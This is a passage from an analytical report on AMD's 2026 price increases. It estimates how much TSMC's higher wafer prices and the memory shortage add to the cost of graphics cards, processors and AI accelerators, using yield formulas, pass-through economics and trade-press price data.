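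TSMC's increase may also have given AMD a convenient reason for a rise it wanted anyway. When Nikkei's report appeared, Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, described a discussion of whether chip companies would now find it easier to change their own prices. A widely reported increase gives all of TSMC's customers the same explanation for raising prices, and makes competitors less likely to hold theirs down. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* noted in July that AMD and Intel had already raised prices in 2026 because of rising costs. Intel, which makes many of its chips in its own factories, then planned another increase for October, so the pressure on prices that autumn did not come only from TSMC.

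The size of AMD's increase is the best evidence that it had causes other than TSMC's wafer prices. A 10% rise would more than cover a 10% increase in wafer costs, and it reportedly applied to products made on very different nodes. AMD did say at the Citi conference that it was not raising prices simply to widen its margins, but this is weak evidence because a company would tell its customers that whether or not it was true.

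These explanations are compatible, and AMD probably had more than one reason. AMD's next price changes should help show how much of the autumn increase was meant to cover the 2027 wafer prices. If AMD raises prices again in spring 2027 and again cites TSMC, the autumn increase probably covered something else. If AMD leaves its prices alone when the more expensive wafers arrive, it more likely charged for them in advance.

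## How much does a 10% dearer wafer add to the cost of a chip?

A 10% increase in TSMC's wafer price adds roughly $16 to the cost of the graphics chip in AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT and about $2 to that of a small processor die. Neither company publishes the numbers needed for an exact calculation, but outsiders can make a reasonable estimate from the die size, defect rate and wafer price.

### Dies per wafer and yield

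A standard estimate of how many whole dies fit on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

Here r is the radius of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The term πr²/A is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, which is the number of dies the wafer would hold if no silicon were wasted. Some is wasted because rectangles don't fill a circle, and a die that crosses the edge is useless. The term 2πr/√(2A) estimates how many dies are lost this way by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

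The simplest formula for the yield is:

yield = exp(−A·D)

D is the average number of defects per unit of area, so A·D is the average number per die. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the exponential function exp(−A·D) gives the chance that a die has none.

Both formulas are approximations. The estimate of dies per wafer is a little too high because it ignores the wafer's unusable rim and the gaps between dies where the saw cuts. The yield estimate is often too low for large dies because real defects tend to cluster, and five defects on one die ruin only that die.

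### The chip in the RX 9070 XT

The RX 9070 XT's graphics chip is a single die of about 357 mm², which TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre process. The wafer has a radius of 150 mm, so:

dies per wafer = 70,686/357 − 942/26.7 = 198 − 35 = 163

A common assumption for a well-established process is 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The die's area is 3.57 cm², so A·D is 0.357 and the yield is exp(−0.357), or 70%. That leaves about 114 good dies. If the wafer costs $18,000, each good die costs $158. A 10% increase in the wafer price, to $19,800, adds $16 per good die, bringing it to $174.

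The cost of the silicon goes up by 10% whatever the size and yield of the die. Those two inputs only determine how many dollars the 10% comes to, and the defect rate makes a large difference to that:

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies | Cost of a good die | Added by a 10% dearer wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 136 | $132 | $13 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 114 | $158 | $16 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 80 | $226 | $23 |

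AMD can also sell many of the dies that are counted here as waste. The cheaper RX 9070 uses the same chip with some of its processing units switched off, so a die with a defect in one of those units can go into that card. If AMD sold all 163 dies, they would cost $111 each on average, and a 10% rise in the wafer price would add $11 to that. The real increase is probably between $11 and $16 per die, if the other inputs are right.

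### What TSMC charges for a wafer

The wafer price is harder to determine. For the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) reported that 33% of its wafer revenue came from its 5-nanometre technology, the family that includes the 4-nanometre processes. But TSMC does not report how many wafers it sold at each node, so outsiders cannot calculate an average price per wafer, and even specialists have to model it. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), a series of presentations for the chip industry, bases its estimates on an in-house cost model, a database of factories and TSMC's accounts.

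The $18,000 comes from *TSMC to raise advanced-process prices by up to 10 percent* (van Gerven, 2025), which gave it as the reported price of a 5-nanometre wafer in September 2025. It may already have been out of date. According to *TSMC to Raise Wafer Prices by 10% in 2025, Customers Seemingly Agree* (AleksandarK), the bank Morgan Stanley expected in November 2024 that 4-nanometre-class wafers would rise from $18,000 to about $20,000 during 2025. For some customers, that was 25% more than in early 2021.

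TSMC then reportedly raised its prices again for 2026. Van Gerven relayed expected increases of about 5% for mobile chips, 7% for processors and up to 10% for high-performance and AI chips. Adding 5–10% to the two starting prices gives a range of $18,900 to $22,000 for a 4-nanometre wafer in 2026. At $22,000, a good RX 9070 XT die costs $193, and a further 10% rise in the wafer price would add $19.

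That range excludes the increase expected for 2027. TSMC had already charged up to 15% more for certain 3-nanometre wafers in the second half of 2026, according to 董 in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*.

Estimates for newer nodes differ even more. In autumn 2025 TrendForce relayed one figure of around $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and another of $25,000–27,000, and both accounts put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000. 董 also gave $30,000 as the starting price at 2 nanometres, 10–20% above the price at 3 nanometres. That implies $25,000–27,300 for a 3-nanometre wafer, which matches TrendForce's higher figure, but both may well repeat the same estimate. The reported 15% increase would raise a $27,000 wafer to about $31,000, above the starting price at 2 nanometres, so at least one of these numbers is probably old.

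These newer nodes matter for AMD's coming data-centre chips. On a $30,000 wafer, a die the size of the RX 9070 XT's would cost $263 at the same defect rate, and a 10% increase in the wafer price would add $26. The real cost would probably be higher at first, because a new process usually has more defects.

### Compared with the price of a card

The RX 9070 XT has a suggested price of $599, and shops were selling it at that price in November 2025, according to Wccftech's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT & RX 9070 Now Available At MSRPs* (2025). By June 2026 it usually cost $700–800, according to Khan's *Radeon RX 9070 XT Drops To $649 On Amazon* (2026), an article about one cheaper offer. PC Format's *Radeony RX 9000 drożeją* (2026), a Polish summary of a Wccftech report, gave a price above $1,000 in August, which is best treated as the upper end.

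An extra $16 is a little under 3% of the suggested price of $599 and about 2% of $700–800. The $19 from the more expensive wafer is still only about 3% of the suggested price. If PC Format's figure was typical, the difference between the June and August prices was at least $200, more than ten times what a 10% rise in the wafer price would add. Wafer prices therefore explain very little of the change in this card's price in 2026. TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) instead blames demand for AI chips, the cost of memory and manufacturers' preference for more profitable business products.

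### A small processor die

AMD's recent Ryzen desktop processors have up to eight cores on a die of about 71 mm². The same formulas give 916 dies per wafer, a yield of 93% and about 854 good dies. At $18,000 a wafer, each good die costs $21, and a 10% increase in the wafer price adds $2.

The graphics die has five times the area of this processor die but costs seven and a half times as much. This is one reason AMD builds processors from several small dies rather than a single large one.

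A complete Ryzen also contains a die that handles memory and other connections, and some models have an extra die of cache memory. If all the silicon together costs three times as much as the processor die alone, the increase is about $6, or a little over 1% of the $499 suggested price of a Ryzen 7 9850X3D. Shops like prices such as $499, so an increase this small might not change the retail price.

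### Is a 10% price rise the same as passing on the cost?

李 described the 10% rise as passing on AMD's higher costs in full. Whether it would do so depends on what "in full" means. Economists call pass-through complete when a $2 increase in costs leads to a $2 increase in the price (Arduini, 2026, *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes*).

Suppose AMD sells a chip for 100 and it costs 50 to make, of which 30 is the wafer. This gives a gross margin of 50%, which is not far from what AMD reports for the company as a whole. A 10% dearer wafer adds 3 to the cost, which is now 53. AMD's profit on each chip then depends on the new price:

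| New price | Profit per chip | Gross margin | Price rise as a share of the cost rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 47.0% | 0% |
| 103 | 50 | 48.5% | 100% |
| 106 | 53 | 50.0% | 200% |
| 110 | 57 | 51.8% | 333% |

At a price of 103, AMD passes on exactly its extra cost, which economists call complete pass-through, and earns the same 50 on each chip as before. Its gross margin still falls, because the same profit is a smaller share of a higher price. Investors watch the margin closely, so AMD might prefer 106, which keeps it at 50%. At 110, the price rise is more than three times the extra cost, and the margin goes up.

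For any chip, let P be the old price, C the old cost, W the part of that cost that pays for the wafer, and t the percentage increase in the wafer price. Then:

price rise that keeps the profit in money = t × W/P

price rise that keeps the percentage margin = t × W/C

With the numbers above, these come to 3% and 6%. A full 10% price rise would keep the profit in money the same only if W equalled P, meaning the chip sold for the price of its silicon. It would keep the percentage margin the same if W equalled C, meaning the wafer was the only cost, or if every other cost had also risen by 10%.

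AMD doesn't publish what share of a chip's price goes on the wafer, so the 30% is an assumption, but other chip designers' margins offer a rough check. A company that doesn't raise its prices when wafer prices rise loses t × W/P from its gross margin. TechSpot reported in November that Taiwanese chip designers could lose 4–5 percentage points of margin if they didn't pass on the increases for 2027, which ranged from 10% to more than 20%. That implies wafers cost them roughly 20–50% of the selling price. AMD sells very different products, but 30% is at least believable. If the true share were 40%, AMD would need a 4% increase to keep its profit per chip, or 8% to keep its margin, both less than the reported 10%.

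The difference between keeping the same profit in dollars and keeping the same percentage margin grows with each company in the chain. If every company passes on only the extra cost, the additional $16 for the RX 9070 XT's die adds $16 to the price of the card. If AMD keeps a 50% margin, it charges $32 more for the chip. If the board partner, distributor and shop then together add 50%, as in the $400 card that sold for $600, the buyer pays about $47 more, or 8% of the suggested price.

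### What economic theory predicts

How much of a cost increase a company passes on depends on its competitors and customers. In the simplest case, many sellers offer identical chips and competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making one. If that cost rises by 3, the price must also rise by 3, a pass-through of 100%, because otherwise every seller would lose money.

This assumes that the industry can make more or fewer chips at the same cost per chip. In a competitive market where the cost depends on the volume, the formula is:

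pass-through = S/(S + E)

S is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises 1%, and E is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. When S is large, buyers pay nearly all of the cost increase. Sellers absorb more of it if buyers can easily do without the product, which makes E large.

Economists first worked out these results for taxes, and a more expensive wafer works much like a tax on each chip. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extended the results to markets where individual companies have some power over the price. AMD sells in such markets, since it has only a few large competitors.

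The easiest case to work through is a single seller whose sales fall in a straight line as the price goes up. *Using the Economics of the Pass-Through in Proving Antitrust Injury* sets it out as follows. Customers buy a − bp units at price p, where a and b are fixed numbers. Each unit costs c to make, and the company also has fixed costs F, which don't depend on how much it sells. Its profit is:

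(a − bp)(p − c) − F

A slightly higher price brings in more on each unit but loses some sales. Profit is highest where these two effects balance, which is at:

p = a/(2b) + c/2

The cost c is multiplied by one half in the formula for the best price, so a $1 increase in c raises that price by only 50 cents. Pass-through is therefore 50%, even though the seller has no competition. The seller absorbs the other half because passing on the full increase would lose too many sales.

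For the chip that costs 50 and sells for 100, if a is 150 and b is 1, the company sells 50 chips. When the cost rises to 53, the best price is 75 + 26.5, or 101.5. At 110 the company would sell 40 chips and earn 2,280 before fixed costs, only about 3% less than the 2,352 it would earn at the best price. Because the loss is so small, a company that doesn't know its customers' exact demand could easily end up some way from the best price.

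A company with market power can also have high pass-through. The straight line is mostly a convenience, and is a fair approximation only over a narrow range of prices. Suppose instead that a 1% price rise always reduces the company's sales by about 2%. Its most profitable price is then twice its cost. If the cost rises from 50 to 53, the price rises from 100 to 106, and pass-through is 200%. The company's margin stays at 50%, so the third row of the table can be a normal response to a cost increase.

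Customers' price sensitivity is therefore not enough to predict pass-through, which also depends on how that sensitivity changes as the price rises. That change is much harder to observe. 李 argued that AMD could pass on costs most easily for AI accelerators, because cloud companies need computing power urgently and care less about price than gamers do. Their lower sensitivity does let AMD charge a higher price and earn a higher margin, but AMD could have charged that price before wafers became more expensive.

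How much of a cost increase a company can pass on also depends on whether its competitors face the same increase. In a standard model with two identical companies and straight-line demand, a cost increase that affects both raises the price by two thirds of the increase. If only one company faces the increase, it can pass on less, because customers can switch to the other. Nvidia also buys its wafers from TSMC, so AMD runs less risk when it passes on a wafer price increase in graphics chips. The risk is greater in processors, because Intel makes many of its processors itself, although Intel was also raising its prices that autumn.

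Evidence from other industries points to a price nearer 103 than 110. Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, studied detailed price data for gasoline and food products and found that a commodity cost increase of $1 per unit often raised the final price by $1. A 10% increase in the commodity cost therefore raised the final price by less than 10%, because the final price was higher than the commodity cost to begin with. A chip's price is also higher than its wafer cost, but food and gasoline are ordinary goods with many sellers, so this is only a loose guide to AMD.

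A cost increase of 3 does not raise the price to 110 in any of these examples, but stronger demand could. In the straight-line example, 110 becomes the best price if customers want 67 chips at the old price instead of 50. A shortage has a similar effect. If AMD can get only enough wafers for 50 chips, and customers want 10 more than before at any given price, it can sell all 50 at 110, whether the wafer in each chip costs 30 or 33. That may be close to AMD's position in data-centre chips, since TSMC could not meet demand for its newest processes. A 10% increase in the price of those chips would mainly reflect what customers were willing to pay.

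### Other costs and lost sales

AMD could reasonably reply that its other costs rose too. In the example, these other costs come to 20 per chip. If they also rose by 10%, the total cost would be 55, and a price of 110 would keep AMD's margin at 50%. For the price increase to do no more than cover AMD's added costs, the other costs would have to rise by 35%.

Memory is the best candidate for such an increase, at least for graphics kits. Funk relayed a claim that GDDR6 prices had risen 8–10% in the third quarter of 2026. But AMD doesn't supply memory with boxed Ryzen processors or chipsets, so memory prices can't justify the same 10% rise on everything it sells.

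The evidence on packaging prices is mixed. AleksandarK reported in 2024 that TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of memory into one large chip, would become 20% more expensive over two years. AMD uses it for AI accelerators, not for the RX 9070 XT. TechSpot wrote in November 2026 that packaging and testing prices in general had not yet risen further, although chip designers expected that they might. Freight may have gone up too, but it is a small part of a chip's cost because chips are light and valuable.

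AMD could also reply that a higher margin on each chip may not raise its total profit, since it may sell fewer chips. At a price of 110 it earns 57 per chip instead of 50, so its total profit rises only if sales fall by less than about 12%. In the straight-line example sales fall by 20%, so its total profit falls.

Lower sales also leave AMD with fewer chips over which to spread its engineering costs. Companies sometimes raise prices for this reason, but in theory they shouldn't. The fixed costs F don't affect the best price in the formula above, because the company has to pay them whatever it charges. If sales are falling because customers want fewer chips, the best price goes down.

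AMD's pricing of two closely related cards also suggests that costs don't fully explain its price rises. In October AMD reportedly raised its graphics prices again but left the RX 9070 XT's price unchanged (Olšan, *Grafické karty Radeon co nevidět zdraží, AMD globálně zvedlo ceny*). The cheaper RX 9070 has the same die and 16 GB of memory. If AMD did raise the price of the RX 9070 but not the XT, wafer and memory costs can't explain the difference.

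## What part did the memory shortage play?

Board Channels blamed TSMC's prices for AMD's price rise, but the press understandably connected it with the RAM crisis, because memory became several times more expensive between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Memory could be part of the reason for price rises on AMD's graphics kits and AI accelerators, which contain DRAM, but not on its desktop processors and chipsets, which don't.

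### Why AI made ordinary memory scarce

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's advanced memory. DDR5 is the main memory of current PCs and servers, and GDDR6 goes on graphics cards. HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies placed next to an AI accelerator's processor, which can then read data much faster. The manufacturers can use much of the same factory capacity for these different kinds, so a wafer they use for one isn't available for another.

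The shortage arose partly because HBM crowded out other memory, which is the common explanation, and partly because cloud companies were ordering a great deal of ordinary server memory. HBM3e, then the leading version of HBM, was more than four times as expensive as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). TrendForce expected the server demand to make DDR5 more profitable than HBM3e from early 2026, and thought that manufacturers might then move capacity back to DDR5.

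Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), a summary of TrendForce's research, attributes the extra orders to AI use expanding from training models to running them, which led cloud companies to buy general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. HBM and server DDR5 were therefore both in demand, and buyers of each had to outbid buyers of the other for production capacity.

Graphics memory (GDDR6 and GDDR7) uses manufacturing processes similar to DDR5's, so its supply was tight in early 2026 even though demand had weakened, according to a TrendForce outlook that MEXC reposted. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), from TrendForce's price-tracking service DRAMeXchange, reported that weaker notebook shipments had reduced demand for graphics memory in the summer, but that prices rose anyway because manufacturers were moving capacity to other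 products.

By October memory manufacturers were cutting GDDR6 production and gradually leaving that market, while some PC brands were considering a return to GDDR6 to save money, according to TrendForce research reported by 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. GDDR6 could therefore stay expensive even if other memory became cheaper. That would be a problem for AMD, which uses GDDR6 on all its current cards, whereas Nvidia uses GDDR7 on nearly all of its own.

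### How far prices rose

Memory has two main prices. Large customers negotiate a contract price, usually for a quarter or longer, and traders pay a spot price for chips they want immediately. TrendForce's figures for contract prices of conventional DRAM, which means everything except HBM, show how the surge developed:

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Reported afterwards |
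| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Forecast in February |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | Forecast |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | Forecast |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | +0–5% each | Forecast |

The first two increases together nearly tripled the price. For the missing second quarter of 2026, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reported another substantial rise and a shortage that had spread to almost every kind of memory.

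TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, showing that global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% larger. Dividing 4.69 by 1.04 gives an average price about 4.5 times that of the year before. Some of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive types of memory, but most of it must be higher prices for the same memory.

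The memory market was still tight when AMD's reported increase was due to take effect. A basic PC memory chip cost $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). Prices were rising more slowly than in the spring, but from a much higher level.

### What the industry expects next

Neither TrendForce nor Counterpoint forecast a fall in prices in 2027. TrendForce's forecasts, as given in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expected smaller increases early in the year and stable prices from around the middle.

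*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources in late October who expected memory supply from the leading manufacturers to drop by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Such a drop is hard to reconcile with small price increases, unless it mainly affects buyers without long-term agreements. Under these agreements, manufacturers promise large customers memory for years ahead, and some agreements limit how far the price can move. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) argues that the agreements leave less memory for everyone else and may end the industry's usual cycle of shortage and glut.

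Memory manufacturers reportedly expect the shortage to last into 2028, or until 2030 in SK Hynix's case. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which reports these forecasts, is a weak source because it is a compilation written by an AI model. The manufacturers also benefit from predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one sign longer contracts.

TrendForce's record is a reason for caution about its forecasts. It first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025, then 18–23%, and they rose 45–50%. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast for the next quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. Both times it had underestimated demand, but it could be overestimating demand now. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and storage chips will grow from 47% of the big cloud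 companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while the total grows by half. That would mean these companies more than double their spending on memory and storage and spend about 9% less on everything else, including processors and buildings. This seems doubtful when they are trying to build data centres as fast as possible.

### How memory gets into the price of a kit

A kit includes GDDR6, so memory prices directly affect its price. In 2025 AMD had agreements that fixed what it paid for memory, which helped it keep card prices fairly stable. Those agreements expired in 2026, according to the Chinese report that TrendForce relayed in July. AMD then had to buy memory at prices closer to the current level, after most of the increase had happened.

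A company whose memory contract ends after prices have tripled faces the whole increase at once, and it may pass that increase on over several quarters to avoid shocking its customers. This explains why AMD might raise its prices several times even as memory prices were rising more slowly. AMD had still not covered its higher costs after several price increases in 2026, according to *AMD或在11月再次涨价 提高GPU+GDDR6显存供货价格* (吕, 2026).

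AMD reprices its kits each quarter based on what they cost it, according to 吕, who relays Board Channels. After GDDR6 prices rose 8–10% in the third quarter of 2026, AMD reportedly charged more for kits in the fourth, when the increase described in the September post was due. Memory prices fit this timing better than wafer prices do, since most reports put TSMC's next increase in January 2027.

Board partners can't easily check AMD's reasons for the price rise because they see a single price for the graphics chip and memory together. HWCooling's *Graphics cards to get more expensive, board partners raise prices* notes that a seller could offset cheaper memory with a more expensive graphics chip. AMD could also charge more for the chip and attribute the increase to memory.

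The trade press has not been consistent about the reasons either. HotHardware attributed AMD's August increase to the memory shortage, while 吕 attributed it to TSMC's higher prices, in terms very close to those of the September post. 吕 may have combined the two reports. But if writers can give either reason for the same increase, the reason given in any one of these articles is not strong evidence.

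### The memory on a 16 GB card

The RX 9070 XT has 16 GB of GDDR6. Tom's Hardware (2025) gave spot prices from DRAMeXchange that work out to $2.44 per gigabyte in July 2025 and $3.94 in early December. By July 2026 the price was about $7.50, according to TrendForce's summary. If the July figure is a fair starting point, the 8–10% rise reported for the third quarter would bring the price to $8.10–8.25 by the end of September.

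| Date | Price per GB | 16 GB | Added by 10% dearer memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.44 | $39 | $4 |
| December 2025 | $3.94 | $63 | $6 |
| July 2026 | $7.50 | $120 | $12 |
| September 2026 | $8.10–8.25 | $130–132 | $13 |

The July 2025 figure agrees with TechSpot, which put 16 GB of GDDR6 in the low $40s at normal prices. The later figures are a less certain guide to AMD's costs, because AMD buys in large quantities under contract and may pay less than the spot price. The December and earlier quotes are also for 1 GB chips, whereas an eight-chip card uses 2 GB chips.

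A 10% rise in the wafer price adds about $16 to the cost of this card's graphics chip, or between $11 and $19 with other plausible inputs. In the summer of 2025, a 10% rise in memory prices would have added a quarter as much as the same rise in wafer prices. By September 2026, the two increases would have added nearly equal amounts, because memory had become a much larger part of the cost.

Memory prices rose by far more than 10%. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the price of 16 GB of memory went up by about $81. TSMC's reported increase of 5–10% for 2026 would have added $8–16 to the cost of the graphics chip over roughly the same time. Memory therefore added at least five times as much to the cost of the card as TSMC's increase.

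Memory may explain only part of a further 10% rise in the kit's price in the fourth quarter. Suppose the kit cost board partners $300 before the shortage, and AMD has since added exactly the extra $81 for memory. The kit now costs $381, so another 10% adds $38. The third-quarter rise in GDDR6 prices explains $10–12 of that. If AMD also charged in advance for a 10% rise in wafer prices, that would explain another $16. The remaining $10–12 would have to come from other costs, a higher margin, or older increases that AMD had not yet passed on.

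The formula for wafer costs can be turned round for memory. If K is the price of a kit and M the cost of its memory, a 10% rise in the kit price only covers AMD's extra cost if memory prices rise by:

10% × K/M

If a kit costs $381 and includes $120 of memory, memory prices would have to rise about 32% to account for a 10% increase in the kit's price. GDDR6 rose by less than a third of that in the third quarter. Much of the rest plausibly comes from earlier cost increases that AMD's old contracts had delayed.

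The cost of memory also doesn't fully explain shop prices. The 16 GB of memory on an RX 9070 XT cost about $120 in July. If the card's price really rose from $700–800 in June to more than $1,000 in August, the increase was larger than the entire cost of its memory. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*, reported in late July that Chinese shops had begun stockpiling cards because they expected memory prices to rise again. Stockpiling can raise prices by much more than the underlying cost.

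Old stock had the opposite effect earlier in the year. In May, the German hardware site Igor's Lab argued that the RX 9070 XT was still relatively cheap only because shop prices did not yet reflect all of the increase in its cost, according to PC Gamer's *If this breakdown of the full cost of producing your favourite graphics*. PC Gamer named memory as the main cause of higher card prices and TSMC's wafers as a smaller one, which agrees with the calculation above.

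### Processors and chipsets

More expensive DRAM doesn't raise AMD's costs for desktop processors or chipsets. Even a processor's cache is a different kind of memory, which TSMC makes on its own wafers.

DRAM prices can still affect the prices of these products through demand, and for desktop processors the effect should be downward. Burke and colleagues found that a 64 GB set of DDR5 modules had gone from $240 to $1,300–1,400 in a year. Someone building a PC with that much memory pays over $1,000 more, while a 10% rise on a $499 processor adds $50. Some people will put off buying the whole PC, so AMD will sell fewer processors. A company would normally respond by cutting prices.

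When cloud companies need more general-purpose servers, they buy processors and memory together, so the same demand raises both prices. DRAMeXchange reported in July that a shortage of processors was itself holding back server shipments. A price rise for AMD's EPYC server chips could therefore coincide with the memory shortage without being caused by it.

AMD had also raised processor prices before, apparently for reasons unrelated to memory. On 1 December 2025 it started charging distributors more for Ryzen 9000 and older chips, according to Notebookcheck's *AMD quietly raises CPU prices*. The article says DRAM costs did not cause the increase and suggests higher wafer costs or the end of holiday discounts instead. This is Notebookcheck's judgement, as AMD had given no reason, but it is sensible because the processors contain no DRAM.

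### AI accelerators

Memory matters most for AMD's accelerators. The research group Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13% for processor dies and 15% for TSMC's advanced packaging.

A 10% rise in HBM prices would therefore have added 6.3% to the cost of components, compared with 1.3% for a 10% rise in the cost of the processor dies. If TSMC also charged 10% more for packaging, its increases for dies and packaging would together add 2.8%. These figures are averages across four companies, and AMD's proportions may differ. Epoch's ranges are also wide, but even with HBM at the bottom of its widest range (54%) and processor dies at the top of theirs (19%), a 10% rise in HBM prices would add almost three times as much to the cost of components as a 10%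 rise in the cost of the dies.

HBM prices were also rising faster than wafer prices by the time of the September report. TrendForce estimated an increase of 8–13% in the third quarter and forecast another 15–20% for the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Together, these would raise prices by 24–36% in half a year. If HBM was still 63% of component costs beforehand, those costs would rise by 15–22%. For an accelerator that sells for twice what its components cost, AMD would need to charge about 8–11% more to keep the same profit per chip, a range that includes the reported 10% rise.

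This estimate assumes that AMD pays the current price, which it may not if it fixed its HBM prices a year ahead. TrendForce's figures also combine several versions of HBM, so part of the rise may come from customers switching to newer, more expensive memory. Still, accelerators are the only products on Board Channels' list for which recent memory prices alone could justify an increase of about 10%.

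The larger increase may come in 2027. In June TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise several-fold in 2027, according to the title of its report, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, as reposted by NewMaxx (2026). By November it forecast a 2027 price of $3–5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the next version, or $24–44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the memory in an accelerator with 400 GB of HBM4 would cost $9,600–17,600. The $8,000 difference between the low and high forecasts is far more than any reported change in TSMC's prices would add per accelerator.

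### How much of the September report memory could explain

The memory shortage could explain much of the reported price rise for graphics kits, and possibly all of the rise for accelerators. It can't explain an increase for chipsets, or for Ryzen processors if AMD did include them in the rise.

The uniform percentage also suggests that memory was not the only reason. An increase meant to cover memory should depend on how much memory the product contains. According to a December 2025 leak reported by Tom's Hardware, AMD would raise its recommended prices this way, by $20 for cards with 8 GB and $40 for cards with 16 GB. A flat 10% on products ranging from those with no DRAM to those whose cost is mostly HBM looks more like a general price rise.

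Board Channels may have combined two separate changes. AMD was already due to raise kit prices in the fourth quarter, through its quarterly review, because of GDDR6. If it was raising chipset prices at the same time, TSMC's prices offered a single explanation for both. Comparing kit prices for the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the same card could help show what AMD was charging for. If the 16 GB kit went up by about twice as many dollars as the 8 GB kit, AMD was mainly charging for memory. If both went up by 10%, it was probably charging for something else as well.

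## How did AMD's prices move before and after the report?

By September 2026 the press had been reporting price rises at AMD for ten months, and several reports gave the same figure of about 10%. Shop prices offer a partial check. The most useful record is a series of surveys by the reviewers Hardware Unboxed, published on TechSpot. For each graphics card, they search price-comparison sites in ten countries, not including China, and record the price of the cheapest model they can confirm is in stock. TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026) explains that these prices are therefore minimums, not averages. Anyone who wants a particular model will usually pay more.

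### The winter and spring increases

In November 2025 AMD reportedly told suppliers it would charge at least 10% more for all its graphics cards in the new year, because memory had become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to allegedly raise graphics card prices by at least 10%* (2025) relayed this from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. It was reportedly AMD's second recent increase, but AMD had absorbed the first itself.

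TweakTown's *AMD will reportedly increase the price of 8GB Radeon GPUs by $20* attributed the leaked increases of $20 for 8 GB cards and $40 for 16 GB cards to Board Channels, a forum that also expected shop prices to rise by up to $85 by the end of the year. TweakTown's *Radeon RX 9000 Series price increases confirmed* reported that an industry source then told Tom's Hardware the increase was $10 for every 8 GB, half the leaked amount, with another increase due in January. If that source was right, Board Channels was correct that the increase would scale with memory but gave twice the actual amount.

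Club386's *AMD Radeon price hikes won’t be as bad as we feared* calculated that the smaller increase would add 3.3–5.7% to suggested prices. In Hardware Unboxed's February survey, the RX 9070 XT had risen from $599 to $700, while the RX 9070, which has the same amount of memory, had risen only from $529 to $570. The 8 GB version of the RX 9060 XT had risen by $51 and the 16 GB version by $31, although memory costs would be expected to raise the 16 GB version's price more.

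In February TweakTown's *AMD's RDNA 4 focus for 2026 will reportedly be one GPU* (2026) relayed another Board Channels post and put the rise in Radeon prices in early 2026 at 5–10%, with more to come soon. That range agrees fairly well with shop prices. Between November and February the RX 9070 XT rose 7% on average worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and the 16 GB RX 9060 XT rose 15%, according to TechRadar. Measuring from November makes the increases look larger, because graphics cards were at their cheapest then, according to TechSpot's July survey (2026).

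The further increases did not reach shops for months. Wccftech's *Australia Buyers Pay Just 9.5% More For GPUs* (2026) found that Radeon prices in April were close to February's. Between February and July, the price of the cheapest RX 9070 XT fell from $700 to $690 in the United States and from €700 to €650 in Germany.

There is less evidence about processors. AMD started charging distributors more on 1 December 2025, by amounts that varied by model, but Notebookcheck had no figures. Many shops were still running holiday discounts, which hid any effect. Willetts (2026), in *Intel and AMD CPU prices are increasing by up to 20%*, cited a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that prices had risen since March by 5–10% for PC processors and 10–20% for server processors. The newspaper expected AMD to add another 16–17% later in the year. Willetts saw little sign of the reported increases in shops.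 The popular Ryzen 7 9800X3D cost a few dollars less than at its March peak in the United States, and was cheaper than ever in Britain.

### One summer increase or two?

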